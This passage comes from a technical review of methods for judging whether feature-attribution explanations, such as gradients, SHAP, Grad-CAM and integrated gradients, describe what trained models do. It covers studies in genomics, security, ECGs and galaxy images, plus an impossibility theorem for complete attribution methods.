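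The researchers trained 390 networks in 26 designs. The designs differed in how they limited overfitting (for example, by adding random noise to the inputs or training on blends of two sequences), whether they rescaled the values between layers (batch normalisation), and which function the first layer applied to its results. Of the 390 networks, 327 reached an AUROC (called AUC in the pneumonia studies) of at least 0.97.

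For each of these networks, the researchers computed a gradient map for every positive sequence and measured its quality as

signal-to-noise ratio = average attribution at the planted motifs ÷ average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere.

The second average covers only the highest background scores because a biologist would mistake those for motifs. If the ratio is 0.5, those background scores are, on average, twice as high as the scores at a real motif.

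Across the 327 networks, this ratio did not correlate with test performance. The table gives averages for three of the ways of limiting overfitting, all with batch normalisation.

| Method of limiting overfitting | AUROC, ReLU first layer | Signal-to-noise, ReLU | AUROC, exponential first layer | Signal-to-noise, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the inputs | 0.977 | 0.88 | 0.981 | 2.98 |
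| Noise added to inputs or hidden layers | 0.982 | 1.10 | 0.976 | 2.79 |
| Standard training | 0.981 | 1.48 | 0.974 | 2.45 |

ReLU, the usual choice, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An exponential function grows faster and faster, so a strong match with a pattern stands out more from weak ones. In all 13 pairs of designs that differed only in which of these functions they used, the exponential version had the higher signal-to-noise ratio. The average ratio was 2.1 for exponential designs and 1.0 for ReLU designs, but the average AUROC was 0.978 for both, so choosing by test score would not have favored the function with much better attributions.

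Majdandzic and colleagues suggest benign overfitting as the cause, but the experiment did not measure how much noise each network had fitted. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a review from the same laboratory, repeats the suggestion and also describes a problem with the gradient itself. A network receives each DNA letter as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the others 0. The gradient measures how the output would change if the input moved towards a mixture of letters, which never occurs in real DNA. Training does little to control how a network responds to such inputs, and this adds noise to its gradient maps.

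### Judging attributions without an answer key

Nobody knows the correct map for a real genome. Majdandzic and colleagues therefore looked for signs of quality that don't require one. They reasoned that a motif should turn up in the maps of many sequences, while false scores should fall on different letters each time. Both of their measures compare a distribution p, taken from the highest-scoring 10% of positions in each sequence, with a less structured distribution q. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

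Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Suppose there are four possible patterns, and each makes up a quarter of the DNA. If one of them makes up 70% of the highlighted positions and the others make up 10% each, the divergence is 0.7 ln 2.8 + 0.3 ln 0.4 = 0.45. If all four are equally common in the highlighted positions, the divergence is 0.

The first measure compares the frequencies of six-letter words in the highlighted stretches with their frequencies in all the test sequences. The second ignores the letters in the sequence and uses only the attributions. Each position has four attributions, one for each possible letter. After a standard correction they add up to zero, so three numbers are enough to describe them. The researchers averaged these numbers over three neighbouring positions and treated the result as a vector in three-dimensional space. If a network responds to a few motifs, many vectors should point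 in the same few directions. The measure compares the distribution of directions with a blurred copy of itself.

Both measures tended to be higher for networks with better signal-to-noise ratios. The published averages for the 26 designs also allow a comparison with test performance. The table shows how each quantity correlates with the signal-to-noise ratio.

| Quantity | All 26 designs | 13 ReLU designs | 13 exponential designs |
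|---|---|---|---|
| Test AUROC | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Consistency of six-letter words | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Consistency of attribution directions | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The direction measure does best overall, largely because it separates the exponential designs from the ReLU ones. Among the ReLU designs it is nearly useless, while the word count does much better and test AUROC does fairly well. These correlations are rough, with only 13 designs in each group, but they qualify the main finding, because among similar networks the more accurate ones may have better attributions even when the relationship disappears in a mixed collection.

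Majdandzic and colleagues also applied the measures to 26 networks, taken from an earlier study, that predicted which stretches of real DNA are accessible to proteins. The most accurate networks did not have the most consistent maps. Among the 18 networks that predicted the full experimental signal, rather than only whether a stretch was accessible, the correlation between accuracy and the direction measure was −0.77.

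This does not mean the accurate networks had worse explanations. As Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge, a network that has learned a few motifs well gets a higher consistency score than one that has learned many, though the extra motifs may be why the second network predicts better. A motif whose effect depends on its surroundings also looks less consistent, even if the network has learned it correctly. Nor are consistent maps necessarily correct. If the laboratory procedure left the same artefact in many sequences, a network that relied on it would have very consistent maps.

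### A penalty on jagged attributions

Another approach is to train the network to have cleaner attributions. *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) starts from the fact that motifs are at least six or seven letters long, so attributions should rise and fall over several letters at a time. Attributions that jump up and down from one letter to the next are probably noise.

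The Fourier transform expresses a row of attributions as a sum of waves, where wave i goes through i cycles over the length of the sequence. Let mᵢ be wave i's share of the total size of all the waves. The training loss becomes

prediction loss + λ(1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight wᵢ is 1 for waves up to a cut-off T, and

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + (i − T)^0.2)

for faster ones. For a sequence of 1,000 letters and a shortest motif of seven, T would be about 143. A wave 32 cycles above the cut-off has a weight of 1/3, because 32^0.2 = 2. If 60% of the total came from slow waves and 40% from that one, the term in brackets would be 1 − (0.6 + 0.4/3) = 0.27. If every wave were below the cut-off, it would be 0. The penalty doesn't depend on where the motifs are or how many there are.

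Tseng and colleagues tested the penalty on both real and synthetic DNA. The synthetic sequences contained the motif of one transcription factor, SPI1. On average, 21.8% of the attribution fell on the planted motifs without the penalty, and 65.9% with it. The penalty acted on gradients during training, but the researchers measured the result with DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, so the improvement extended beyond the scores that the penalty acted on.

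On four real datasets, the penalty also made attributions more similar between runs with different random seeds. For networks that classified sequences into two classes, test accuracy in the best of 30 runs was 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points higher with the penalty than without it, depending on the dataset.

The penalty evidently changed what the networks used as well as how their maps looked. Stretches of DNA that control genes often contain more of the letters G and C than other stretches. This helps prediction, but a biologist learns little from it about which proteins bind there. In a simulation that steadily increased the G and C content of the positive class's background, networks trained with the penalty relied on this clue less than ordinary ones did, even as it became more informative. That would have been a drawback if the aim had been prediction alone.

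### Better predictions with worse attributions

Tseng and colleagues also compared their penalty with weight decay, a standard method that penalises the squares of a network's weights. They trained networks to predict where SPI1 binds in real DNA. Nobody knows exactly which letters mattered, but the experiment locates each binding site to within about 200 letters. They used two measures to assess the attributions. The first is how well ranking letters by attribution picks out that region, where 1 is perfect. The second is the correlation between a letter's attribution and its distance from the centre of the site. This correlation should be negative.

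| Training | Overlap with the binding region | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.595 | −0.433 |
| Weight decay | 0.585 | −0.421 |
| Fourier penalty | 0.616 | −0.442 |

Networks trained with weight decay predicted test data better than those trained with the Fourier penalty or no penalty, but by both measures their attributions were the worst of the three.

However, the differences are small and come from one protein and one type of network. The 200-letter region is also only a rough guide, because it contains many letters that don't matter, and letters outside it may affect binding. Tseng and colleagues don't explain why weight decay had this effect. Perhaps it spreads weight over features that carry similar information, as it would with the two copied features. This can make predictions steadier but attributions more diffuse.

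Choosing a penalty's strength by validation loss had a similar effect. Tseng and colleagues tried two existing penalties, one for differences in attribution between neighbouring letters and one for spreading importance too evenly. At their initial strength, the overlap scores were 0.616 and 0.619, about the same as for the Fourier penalty, but prediction worsened. When they chose the strength with the lowest validation loss, prediction partly recovered and the overlap scores fell to 0.601 and 0.597.

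Prediction and explanation don't always conflict in this way. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021) used synthetic DNA to test various ways of limiting overfitting. Better test performance did not imply better gradient maps, but they saw no clear trade-off either. Well-tuned conventional methods could produce networks that did well on both. Weight decay therefore need not harm attributions, but researchers who tune it only for prediction won't know whether it has.

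### When accuracy varies more widely

The networks of Majdandzic and colleagues were all very accurate. Studies that include poor models as well usually find that explanations improve with accuracy.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) questioned how business researchers use Shapley values. In 42.5% of the 181 papers they reviewed, researchers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world, for example about why customers leave. To see how often this works, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each, in which a known formula produced the outcome. They then changed one feature at a time and checked whether its Shapley value moved in the same direction as the true outcome. The direction score is the proportion of changes in which it did.

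For each dataset, they trained models with different settings and amounts of training data until they had three in each of four bands of test accuracy between 0.70 and 0.90. The direction score rose by an average of 0.104 with each 0.05 increase in accuracy, or about 0.3 from the lowest band to the highest. That is a large difference on a scale where guessing would score about 0.5.

Even so, Wang and colleagues call accuracy "necessary but insufficient". They took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another, and ranked the features by average absolute Shapley value. In one dataset, a feature that ranked first in one model ranked eleventh out of 20 in another. Such cases were in the minority, and on average a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the length of the list.

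The claim that accuracy is insufficient for good explanations is well supported, but the claim that it is necessary needs a qualification. If the target is very noisy, the best possible model may have low accuracy and still get the direction of every effect right. Low accuracy is a warning only if a better model is possible. Wang and colleagues kept the noise the same throughout, so within each dataset a lower score did mean a worse model.

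Krismer and colleagues found that the more accurate of two DNA models also had better explanations. They compared two networks on real binding data for a pair of transcription factors, SOX2 and POU5F1. One had a simple design with no built-in assumptions about the sequence. The other detected 11-letter patterns regardless of position, which suits proteins that can bind anywhere in the sequence. The second network was much more accurate, and its attributions fell almost entirely on the motifs, while those of the first did not. Because a design suited to the problem improved both accuracy and attributions, the comparison doesn't show that raising accuracy by other means would improve the attributions.

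### More training data and steadier rankings

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, studied how predictive accuracy affects descriptive accuracy, using the terms of Murdoch and colleagues. They drew random samples of decreasing size from each of 25 real datasets, 200 at each size, and trained a model on each sample. The smaller samples made the models less accurate. They ranked each model's features by importance and sorted the results into three bands by F1 score.

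One measure was how similar the 200 rankings were, giving more weight to the top places. The other was how often a ranking had the most common top three. Both measures rose with accuracy, for explanations of whole models and of single predictions.

Neither measure compares the ranking with a known truth or with what the model does. Liu and Udell argue that the second measure sets an upper limit on how often the ranking can be correct, since no ranking can occur more often than the most common one. That is true, but the limit is not very informative when it is high, as it would be if every model relied on the same scanner mark.

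Sample size is also a possible, simpler explanation for the experiment's results. Estimates from large samples vary less than estimates from small ones, so adding training data would make the rankings steadier even if accuracy had no effect on explanations. The paper's most useful result may be that, within the most accurate band, plain logistic regression coefficients gave the steadiest rankings for whole models, ahead of Shapley values for large collections of trees. If a simple model predicts well enough, its explanation is less likely to depend on the sample.

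### Whether explanations follow predictions

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used 30,000 small image networks that other researchers had trained with randomly chosen settings, such as the optimiser and the method of drawing the initial weights. For a given image, they estimated how much changing a setting altered the networks' predictions and their explanations, then correlated the two effects within groups of networks of similar accuracy.

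For gradients and integrated gradients, the correlation was higher among more accurate networks, as we would hope. But it stayed well below 1, the value for an imaginary explanation that just repeats the prediction. Karimi and colleagues then shuffled the predictions and recomputed the explanations to estimate how much of a setting's effect on an explanation passed through the prediction. By this estimate, the methods scored further below the imaginary explanation as accuracy rose. For two other methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, hardly any of the effect passed through the prediction. Karimi and colleagues find this concerning because people are likely to deploy the most accurate networks.

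An explanation that repeats the prediction is a strange standard for comparison, though. Two models that rely on different copies of a feature make the same predictions, but accurate explanations of them should differ. Very accurate networks make similar predictions, so most of the remaining differences between their explanations can't correspond to differences in prediction. Some of those differences may be noise, and some may correctly reflect what the networks use. The analysis can't distinguish between these two kinds of difference, so it doesn't show that accurate networks have less accurate explanations. The networks were also tiny, with 4,970 weights each, and all had the same architecture.

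### Heat maps during training

The studies so far compare finished models, but Hossain, Shahal and colleagues (2025), in *RGC*, also followed explanations during training. They sorted 2,060 radio images of galaxies into four classes by the shape of the galaxies' jets, which stream from the centre and may be straight or bent. The two best of their six networks had nearly equal F1 scores, 0.80 for a standard image network called ConvNeXT and 0.79 for their own network, RGC.

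Their heat maps looked quite different. The researchers made the maps with Grad-CAM, which adds up the patterns detected in one layer of a network, weighting each by its gradient. RGC's maps followed the jets and their bends, while ConvNeXT's were smooth ovals that only partly covered the galaxy. Part of this difference may be due to the layers used rather than what the networks had learned, because the maps came from different kinds of layers, and some layers allow finer maps than others.

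The researchers also scored how closely each heat map resembled the outline of the galaxy. The least accurate network, a vision transformer with an F1 score of 0.68, did nearly as well as RGC. Many of its maps were a compact blob around the brightest point. Most of each image is empty sky, so a small blob in the middle probably matches the outline almost everywhere. A good score therefore does not show that a network has learned the galaxy's shape, which separates these classes.

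Over 400 passes through the training data, the vision transformer's resemblance score fell from about 0.87 to 0.62 as its validation loss climbed steeply. We would expect this if overfitting makes explanations worse, but here the validation loss clearly showed the overfitting. The other networks behaved differently. A second transformer also overfitted severely, but its score was low from the start and fluctuated without a clear trend. Two convolutional networks overfitted moderately, and their scores hardly changed. RGC did not overfit, and its score stayed at about 0.97 throughout.

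### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about range. Suppose explanation quality rises in a straight line with accuracy, with the same scatter everywhere, and the correlation over all models is ρ. If we keep only models in a narrow band, so that the standard deviation of accuracy shrinks to a fraction u of its former value, the correlation becomes

ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

With ρ = 0.7 and u = 0.1, the correlation within the band is about 0.10. A strong correlation over the full range almost disappears within the band, even though the underlying relationship is the same.

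Majdandzic and colleagues compared networks that performed similarly. They discarded 63 networks with an AUROC below 0.97, and the average AUROCs of the remaining designs ranged only from 0.973 to 0.983. Wang and colleagues studied models with accuracies from 0.70 to 0.90. At the rate they found, a difference of 0.01 in accuracy would change the direction score by only about 0.02, and differences in score between equally accurate models could easily hide a change that small.

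The usefulness of accuracy depends on how much a model could still gain by learning more of the relevant features, not on any fixed level of accuracy. A model that has missed half of them will predict badly, and its attributions cannot highlight what it hasn't learned. Once models have learned nearly all of them, the remaining differences in test score come from small improvements, chance, and features such as G and C content that help prediction but aren't what the researcher is looking for.

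Range cannot explain everything. Among the 327 networks, the average signal-to-noise ratio varied sixfold between designs, so something other than accuracy must have had a large effect. The comparison of the exponential and ReLU designs suggests that the type of model matters. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) supports this with 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. In more than a third of cases, models with identical predictions gave importance to different features, and the main factor was whether the two models belonged to the same class. The paper argues that more data or better tuning would not remove this disagreement. A change in training can also improve prediction while making attributions slightly worse, as weight decay did.

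This suggests using test performance to discard models that are clearly worse than the best available, and another criterion to choose among the rest. Wang and colleagues tested one such criterion, whether the ten best models for a dataset rank the features similarly. Across their 81 datasets, this agreement correlated at 0.79 with how well Shapley values recovered the true order of importance, while agreement between the models' predictions correlated at only 0.09. Agreement about rankings correlated less strongly, at 0.33, with whether the explanations got the direction of effects right.

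This check needs several models but no answer key, so it is easy to apply to real data. It works best with different types of models, because models of the same type may agree for reasons unrelated to the data. But Wang and colleagues' simulated datasets contained no shortcuts. In hospital records where asthma appears protective, ten accurate models would probably all treat it as protective, and the check would not detect the problem.

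## How to test whether an explanation describes the model

Explanations of ten accurate models can all highlight the same features and still all be wrong about what the models do. To test whether an explanation describes a particular model, researchers need other evidence, such as data generated by a known rule or an experiment on the model itself.

Many studies never look for such evidence. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often show a few hand-picked explanations that seem reasonable, which could never prove a method wrong. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, measured how common this is in genomics. They had a language model extract details from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and one author checked 100 of them and found 98% agreement. 86% of the papers used a single explanation method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and fewer than 3% followed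 up with laboratory experiments. Even those experiments test whether an explanation is true of the biology, not of the model.

### Simulating data from a known rule

Murdoch and colleagues recommend simulation as a partial solution. A researcher writes a simple rule that generates data, trains a model on a large sample, confirms that it predicts new samples almost perfectly, and then checks whether the explanations recover the rule. Murdoch and colleagues argue that a model this accurate has probably recovered "some aspects" of the rule. Grading explanations against the whole rule requires the stronger assumption that the model uses every feature in the rule and no others.

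A model can predict simulated labels almost perfectly without using the features that determine them. Suppose the label is a copy of x₁, and x₂ agrees with x₁ in 99% of the simulated rows. A model that uses only x₂ is right 99% of the time, but a correct explanation of it would score zero for crediting x₂ instead of x₁. Similarly, if a planted pattern decides the label in one case in 1,000, a model that ignores it can still be right 99.9% of the time, and a correct explanation will leave the pattern out.

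Gradients can go wrong even when the model uses the right feature. Let the rule be y = x, and suppose the model has learned

x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The ripple adds only 0.00005 to the average squared error, but the model's slope now swings between −9 and 11 when it should be 1 everywhere. A gradient map would show these slopes correctly, but it would look like noise.

In all these cases the explanation is accurate but gets a bad grade, so the grade is not evidence against the explanation method. Researchers can reduce this risk by making the simulated features independent and giving each one enough influence that a model that ignored it would score visibly worse. They also know the rule's output for any input, so they can test the model directly. If they change only x₁, the correct label changes, but the output of the model that uses x₂ stays the same.

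### Deleting the highest-ranked features

Deletion tests work on any trained model, with no need for simulated data. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, rank the features of an input by importance, set the top k to zero, and record the model's score for the class it originally predicted:

DA_k = f(x with x₁ = 0, …, x_k = 0)_c

Here f is the model, c is the original class, and the features are numbered from the most important down. Warnecke and colleagues call this quantity descriptive accuracy. The name is confusing because a lower value is better. If the ranking is good, the score should drop quickly as k grows. The formula only indirectly measures descriptive accuracy in the sense of Murdoch and colleagues.

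Warnecke and colleagues applied this test to four security systems with test accuracies between 91% and 99%. The table gives the area under the DA_k curve, so lower numbers are better. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, and LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models around one input.

| Method | Android malware, listed features | Malicious PDFs | Android malware, raw code | Software vulnerabilities |
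|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| LEMNA | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

On raw code, only integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation found instructions whose removal made much difference to the predictions. One of the test's strengths is that it doesn't penalise an explanation for being strange. In all four systems, Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security that contributed strongly to the predictions. An explanation that ranked those features low because they looked irrelevant would have scored worse.

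Deleting features one at a time can mislead when features are redundant. Suppose a model's score is 0.9 if either x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.1 if x₃ is present, and an input has all three. Deleting only x₁ or only x₂ changes nothing, because the other is still present. Deleting x₃ lowers the score by 0.1, so x₃ seems to be the only feature that matters. Shapley values give x₁ and x₂ 0.45 each and x₃ 0.1.

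| Features deleted so far | Score, ranking by Shapley value | Score, ranking by single deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting features cumulatively, as Warnecke and colleagues do, shows which ranking is better, but only from the second deletion onward. An analyst who stopped after one deletion would choose the wrong ranking. Models with thousands of overlapping cues may need far more deletions before the score changes.

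Deletion can also create inputs unlike anything the model has seen. An app with one permission removed is still fairly ordinary, but a photograph with hundreds of blacked-out pixels is not. The score may drop because the input is strange, whichever pixels are missing. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen features gives a useful comparison. If that lowers the score just as much, the explanation's ranking is no better than a random one. The gaps can also reveal the answer, as when an explanation marks every stroke of a handwritten 7 and deleting those pixels leaves a hole shaped like a 7.

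Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, used a gentler form of deletion on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, from a collection of 873,710 recordings, and compared 12 attribution methods. They replaced the points each method ranked highest with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus a little noise. Before any replacement, the average AUC for every diagnosis was above 0.95. Replacing 30% of each recording lowered the average AUC to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and to about 0.75 for most methods. For Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the networks performed quite well without the parts that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

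### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called Remove and Retrain to avoid the problem of strange inputs. It removes the highest-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on data with these gaps, they no longer distort its predictions. Retraining can take too much computation, however, and Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, ruled the method out for networks with more than half a million inputs.

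Retraining also tests a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier X-ray example, randomizing the scanner mark cuts the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 50%, which shows that it relies completely on the mark. But if we remove the mark and train a new classifier, that classifier uses the lung shadow and is right 90% of the time. From this five-point drop, we would wrongly conclude that the mark hardly mattered to the original classifier. If two features were identical, removing one and retraining would cause no drop at all, and a correct explanation of the original model would seem wrong.

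Remove and Retrain therefore measures how much of the information in a feature is available elsewhere in the data. This helps when deciding which measurements to stop collecting, but it can't show which features an existing model uses. Simple deletion comes closer to showing this, and it correctly assigns importance to suppressor variables.

### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation that describes what a model has learned should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image networks. Arends and colleagues applied it to one of their networks, which detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, and correlated each new explanation map with the original.

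For all 12 methods, the correlation dropped within the first three steps, along with the network's accuracy. Most of the correlations ended near zero, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) kept some correlation even after every layer was random. Arends and colleagues conclude that these three methods' maps don't depend entirely on the learned weights.

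Yet SmoothGrad had done best when they replaced highly ranked points. The two results are compatible, because a map can depend partly on the shape of the recording and still pick out the points that matter most to the network. The way a map is displayed can also leave some correlation. Suppose a map shows gradient times input, and the gradients before and after randomisation are completely unrelated. If the gradients and inputs all follow independent standard normal distributions, the two signed maps have a correlation of zero. But if the maps show absolute values, as many heatmaps do, the correlation is

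(2/π − 4/π²) / (1 − 4/π²) = 0.39,

because both maps are brighter where the input is large. The correlation left after randomisation therefore needs an explanation before it counts against a method.

Passing the test proves little, since a method that drew a different random pattern for each set of weights would also pass. A more demanding version compares trained networks that should differ in one known respect. The experiment with watermarked cats and dogs made this comparison. Its attribution maps hardly distinguished networks that had learned to use the watermark from networks that had no reason to use it.

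### Planting genetic variants

Researchers can add artificial features to real data so that they know part of the correct answer. Reynolds and Pan did this with genetic data from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They trained a network to predict height from more than half a million real genetic variants and 400 artificial ones. They generated the artificial variants from the participants' recorded heights so that each was weakly correlated with height, either directly or in combination with another variant.

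The variants were of four kinds, with 100 of each. Height changes with each copy of an additive variant, while a dominant variant has its full effect with one copy and a recessive variant only with two. Variants of the fourth kind came in pairs that predicted height only in combination. The table shows how many of each kind appeared in the top 1% of each method's ranking, where about one would be expected by chance.

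| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100 | 99 | 15 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 39 | 1 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 100 | 99 | 24 | 21 |
| Linear test of each variant, no network | 100 | 83 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation method clearly caused some of these failures. SmoothGrad raised the number of recessive variants found from 1 to 24 on the same network, so the network was almost certainly using some that the unsmoothed version missed. Integrated gradients probably missed them because its baseline is the most common genotype, and a variant gets no credit in anyone who has that genotype. Only 10% to 14% of participants carried a given dominant variant, and far fewer had two copies of a recessive one, so the variants' average scores are small even if the network responds strongly to them. SmoothGrad adds noise to the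 inputs, which moves every participant away from the baseline.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining failures came from the explanation methods or from the network. Every method missed about 80 of the 100 paired variants, but Reynolds and Pan don't report checking whether the network had learned to use them. The correlations were very weak, at most 0.07, so the network may well have missed many of these variants too. Shuffling each pair in the test data and checking whether the predictions changed would have shown which pairs the network used.

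Reynolds and Pan also trained a second network with a decoy for each real variant, made by exchanging genotypes between participants. A decoy has realistic frequencies but no connection with height. They assumed that useless real variants would reach the top of a ranking about as often as decoys do, and estimated precision as

1 − (decoys in the top group ÷ real variants in the top group).

For the gradient's top 1%, this was 0.92, with about 900 decoys and 10,800 real variants. For the top 20%, it was 0.36. Integrated gradients scored 0.77 and 0.24. A biologist would count every decoy in the list as a mistake, but including some of them may describe the network correctly, if it used those decoys to fit noise.

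### Planting a shortcut

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, describes a small experiment with a planted shortcut. One network learned to tell cats from automobiles using 300 ordinary photographs of each. A second network learned from the same photographs, but every automobile photograph had a white 5 × 5 pixel square in its top-left corner.

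The second network was right on 98.0% of test images marked in the same way, but on only 63.0% of images without the marker. The first network was right on 86.5% of ordinary images, so a test set with the markers would have hidden the problem. The explanations were then graded by how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the marker's square.

| Network | Test images | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
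|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with markers | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with markers | Unmarked | 56% | 92% |

The top row matters most because it shows that the marker doesn't attract attention merely by being conspicuous, whereas in the watermark experiment with cats and dogs it apparently did. The bottom row is accurate in highlighting the empty corner, even though there is nothing there to see, because the network treats an empty corner as evidence for a cat.

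Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy of the two detectors. That may be true for a small network and one bright square that never moves. On electrocardiograms, Grad-CAM was the worst of the 12 methods at finding the points the networks needed, so its success here is not a good reason to trust it elsewhere.

Birchfield knew where to look for the shortcut, but an auditor normally has to notice it among many other highlighted areas. A fair test of explanations as an auditing tool would give people several models, only some of which have a planted shortcut, without telling them what the shortcut is. It should count false alarms as well as misses, because somebody who distrusts every model will never miss a shortcut. The security study comes closest, since Warnecke and colleagues planted nothing but still found irrelevant features in all four systems. Nobody knows how many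 others they overlooked. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated the usefulness of electrocardiogram heatmaps at 0.66 on a scale from −3 to 3.

### When explanation methods disagree

Analysts often can't run any of these tests on every prediction, so they compare explanation methods. The methods usually disagree. Warnecke and colleagues give the example of a program that writes past the end of a block of memory. Integrated gradients highlighted the call that fills the memory. LIME highlighted a later call that copies it, and counted the first call as evidence against a vulnerability.

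Zhou and colleagues found similar disagreement in a benchmark of five DNA-binding proteins, three pretrained DNA models and five explanation methods. Averaged over all models and proteins, the rank correlation between two methods' scores never exceeded 0.373, and it was slightly negative for one pair. They also compared the methods' 20 highest-ranked positions, dividing the number of positions two lists share by the number that appear in either. The closest pair scored 0.494, which they interpret as agreement on fewer than half of the positions. But two lists of 20 that share m positions score m/(40 − m), so 0.494 means they share about 13 of their 20 positions. The closest two methods therefore agree more than the paper suggests, though the disagreement is still large for most pairs.

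Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. As the bank example showed, a gradient and a deletion score can rank the same two features in opposite orders and both be right. Arends and colleagues found that their 12 methods fell partly into groups based on their underlying mathematics, with correlations of up to 0.96 within a group and low correlations between groups. Agreement is therefore limited evidence too, because two methods that make nearly the same calculation tend to make the same mistakes.

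The other parts of the genomics benchmark show how easily a poor result can be blamed on the wrong cause. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring stretch of DNA overlapped the known binding site. For the protein CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was above one half. For SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero with every method. Deletion also gave poor results for these two proteins, because one of the models remained confident until nearly all of the highest-ranked positions were masked.

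Zhou and colleagues count both results against the explanations. But they chose SP1 and TBP because these proteins bind in regions unusually rich in G and C, or in A and T, so a model could predict binding from the overall mix of letters without finding the motif. Each letter would then be weak evidence, and no short list of positions would be essential, as in the example with redundant features. An accurate explanation of such a model would fail both tests. To check whether a model relies on the mix of letters, researchers could replace the motif while keeping the mix the same, and see whether the prediction changes.

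### An impossibility theorem

Some researchers prefer to choose a method by its mathematical guarantees. Sarpong and Commey point out that these are theorems about the method, so they hold for any model or dataset without an experiment. One popular guarantee is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

Σφⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

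Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that completeness can make a method useless for a common purpose, predicting what the model will do if a feature changes. Their theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
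- The set of possible models is flexible enough to include any behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, joined to straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose a user sees only a feature's scores and has to decide whether raising it would raise or lower the output. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the set. It shows that

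specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity and sensitivity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, and no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better combination than guessing does.

A complete method can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in opposite directions to the same change in that feature. Let the only feature be x, with input x = 1 and baseline x = 0. Model A outputs x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with slope −1, so it outputs 1 at x = 1. Any complete method must give the feature a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1 in both models. But raising x to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. The gradient at x = 1 distinguishes the models, as it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

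A score of zero can also mislead, because a model's output can vary a great deal and still be the same at the input as at the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Values near zero don't support that conclusion without further assumptions.

### Replies to the theorem

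Bilodeau and colleagues address the objection that training may rarely produce the worst case. They use a family of simple curves, ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the score at x = 1 is 0.25a − 1 and the gradient is 2a − 1. The score and gradient have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

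They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the outputs with what the attributions implied. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on images, but each feature there was a single pixel, which seldom has much influence by itself. The image results are therefore weak evidence about explanations that highlight whole regions.

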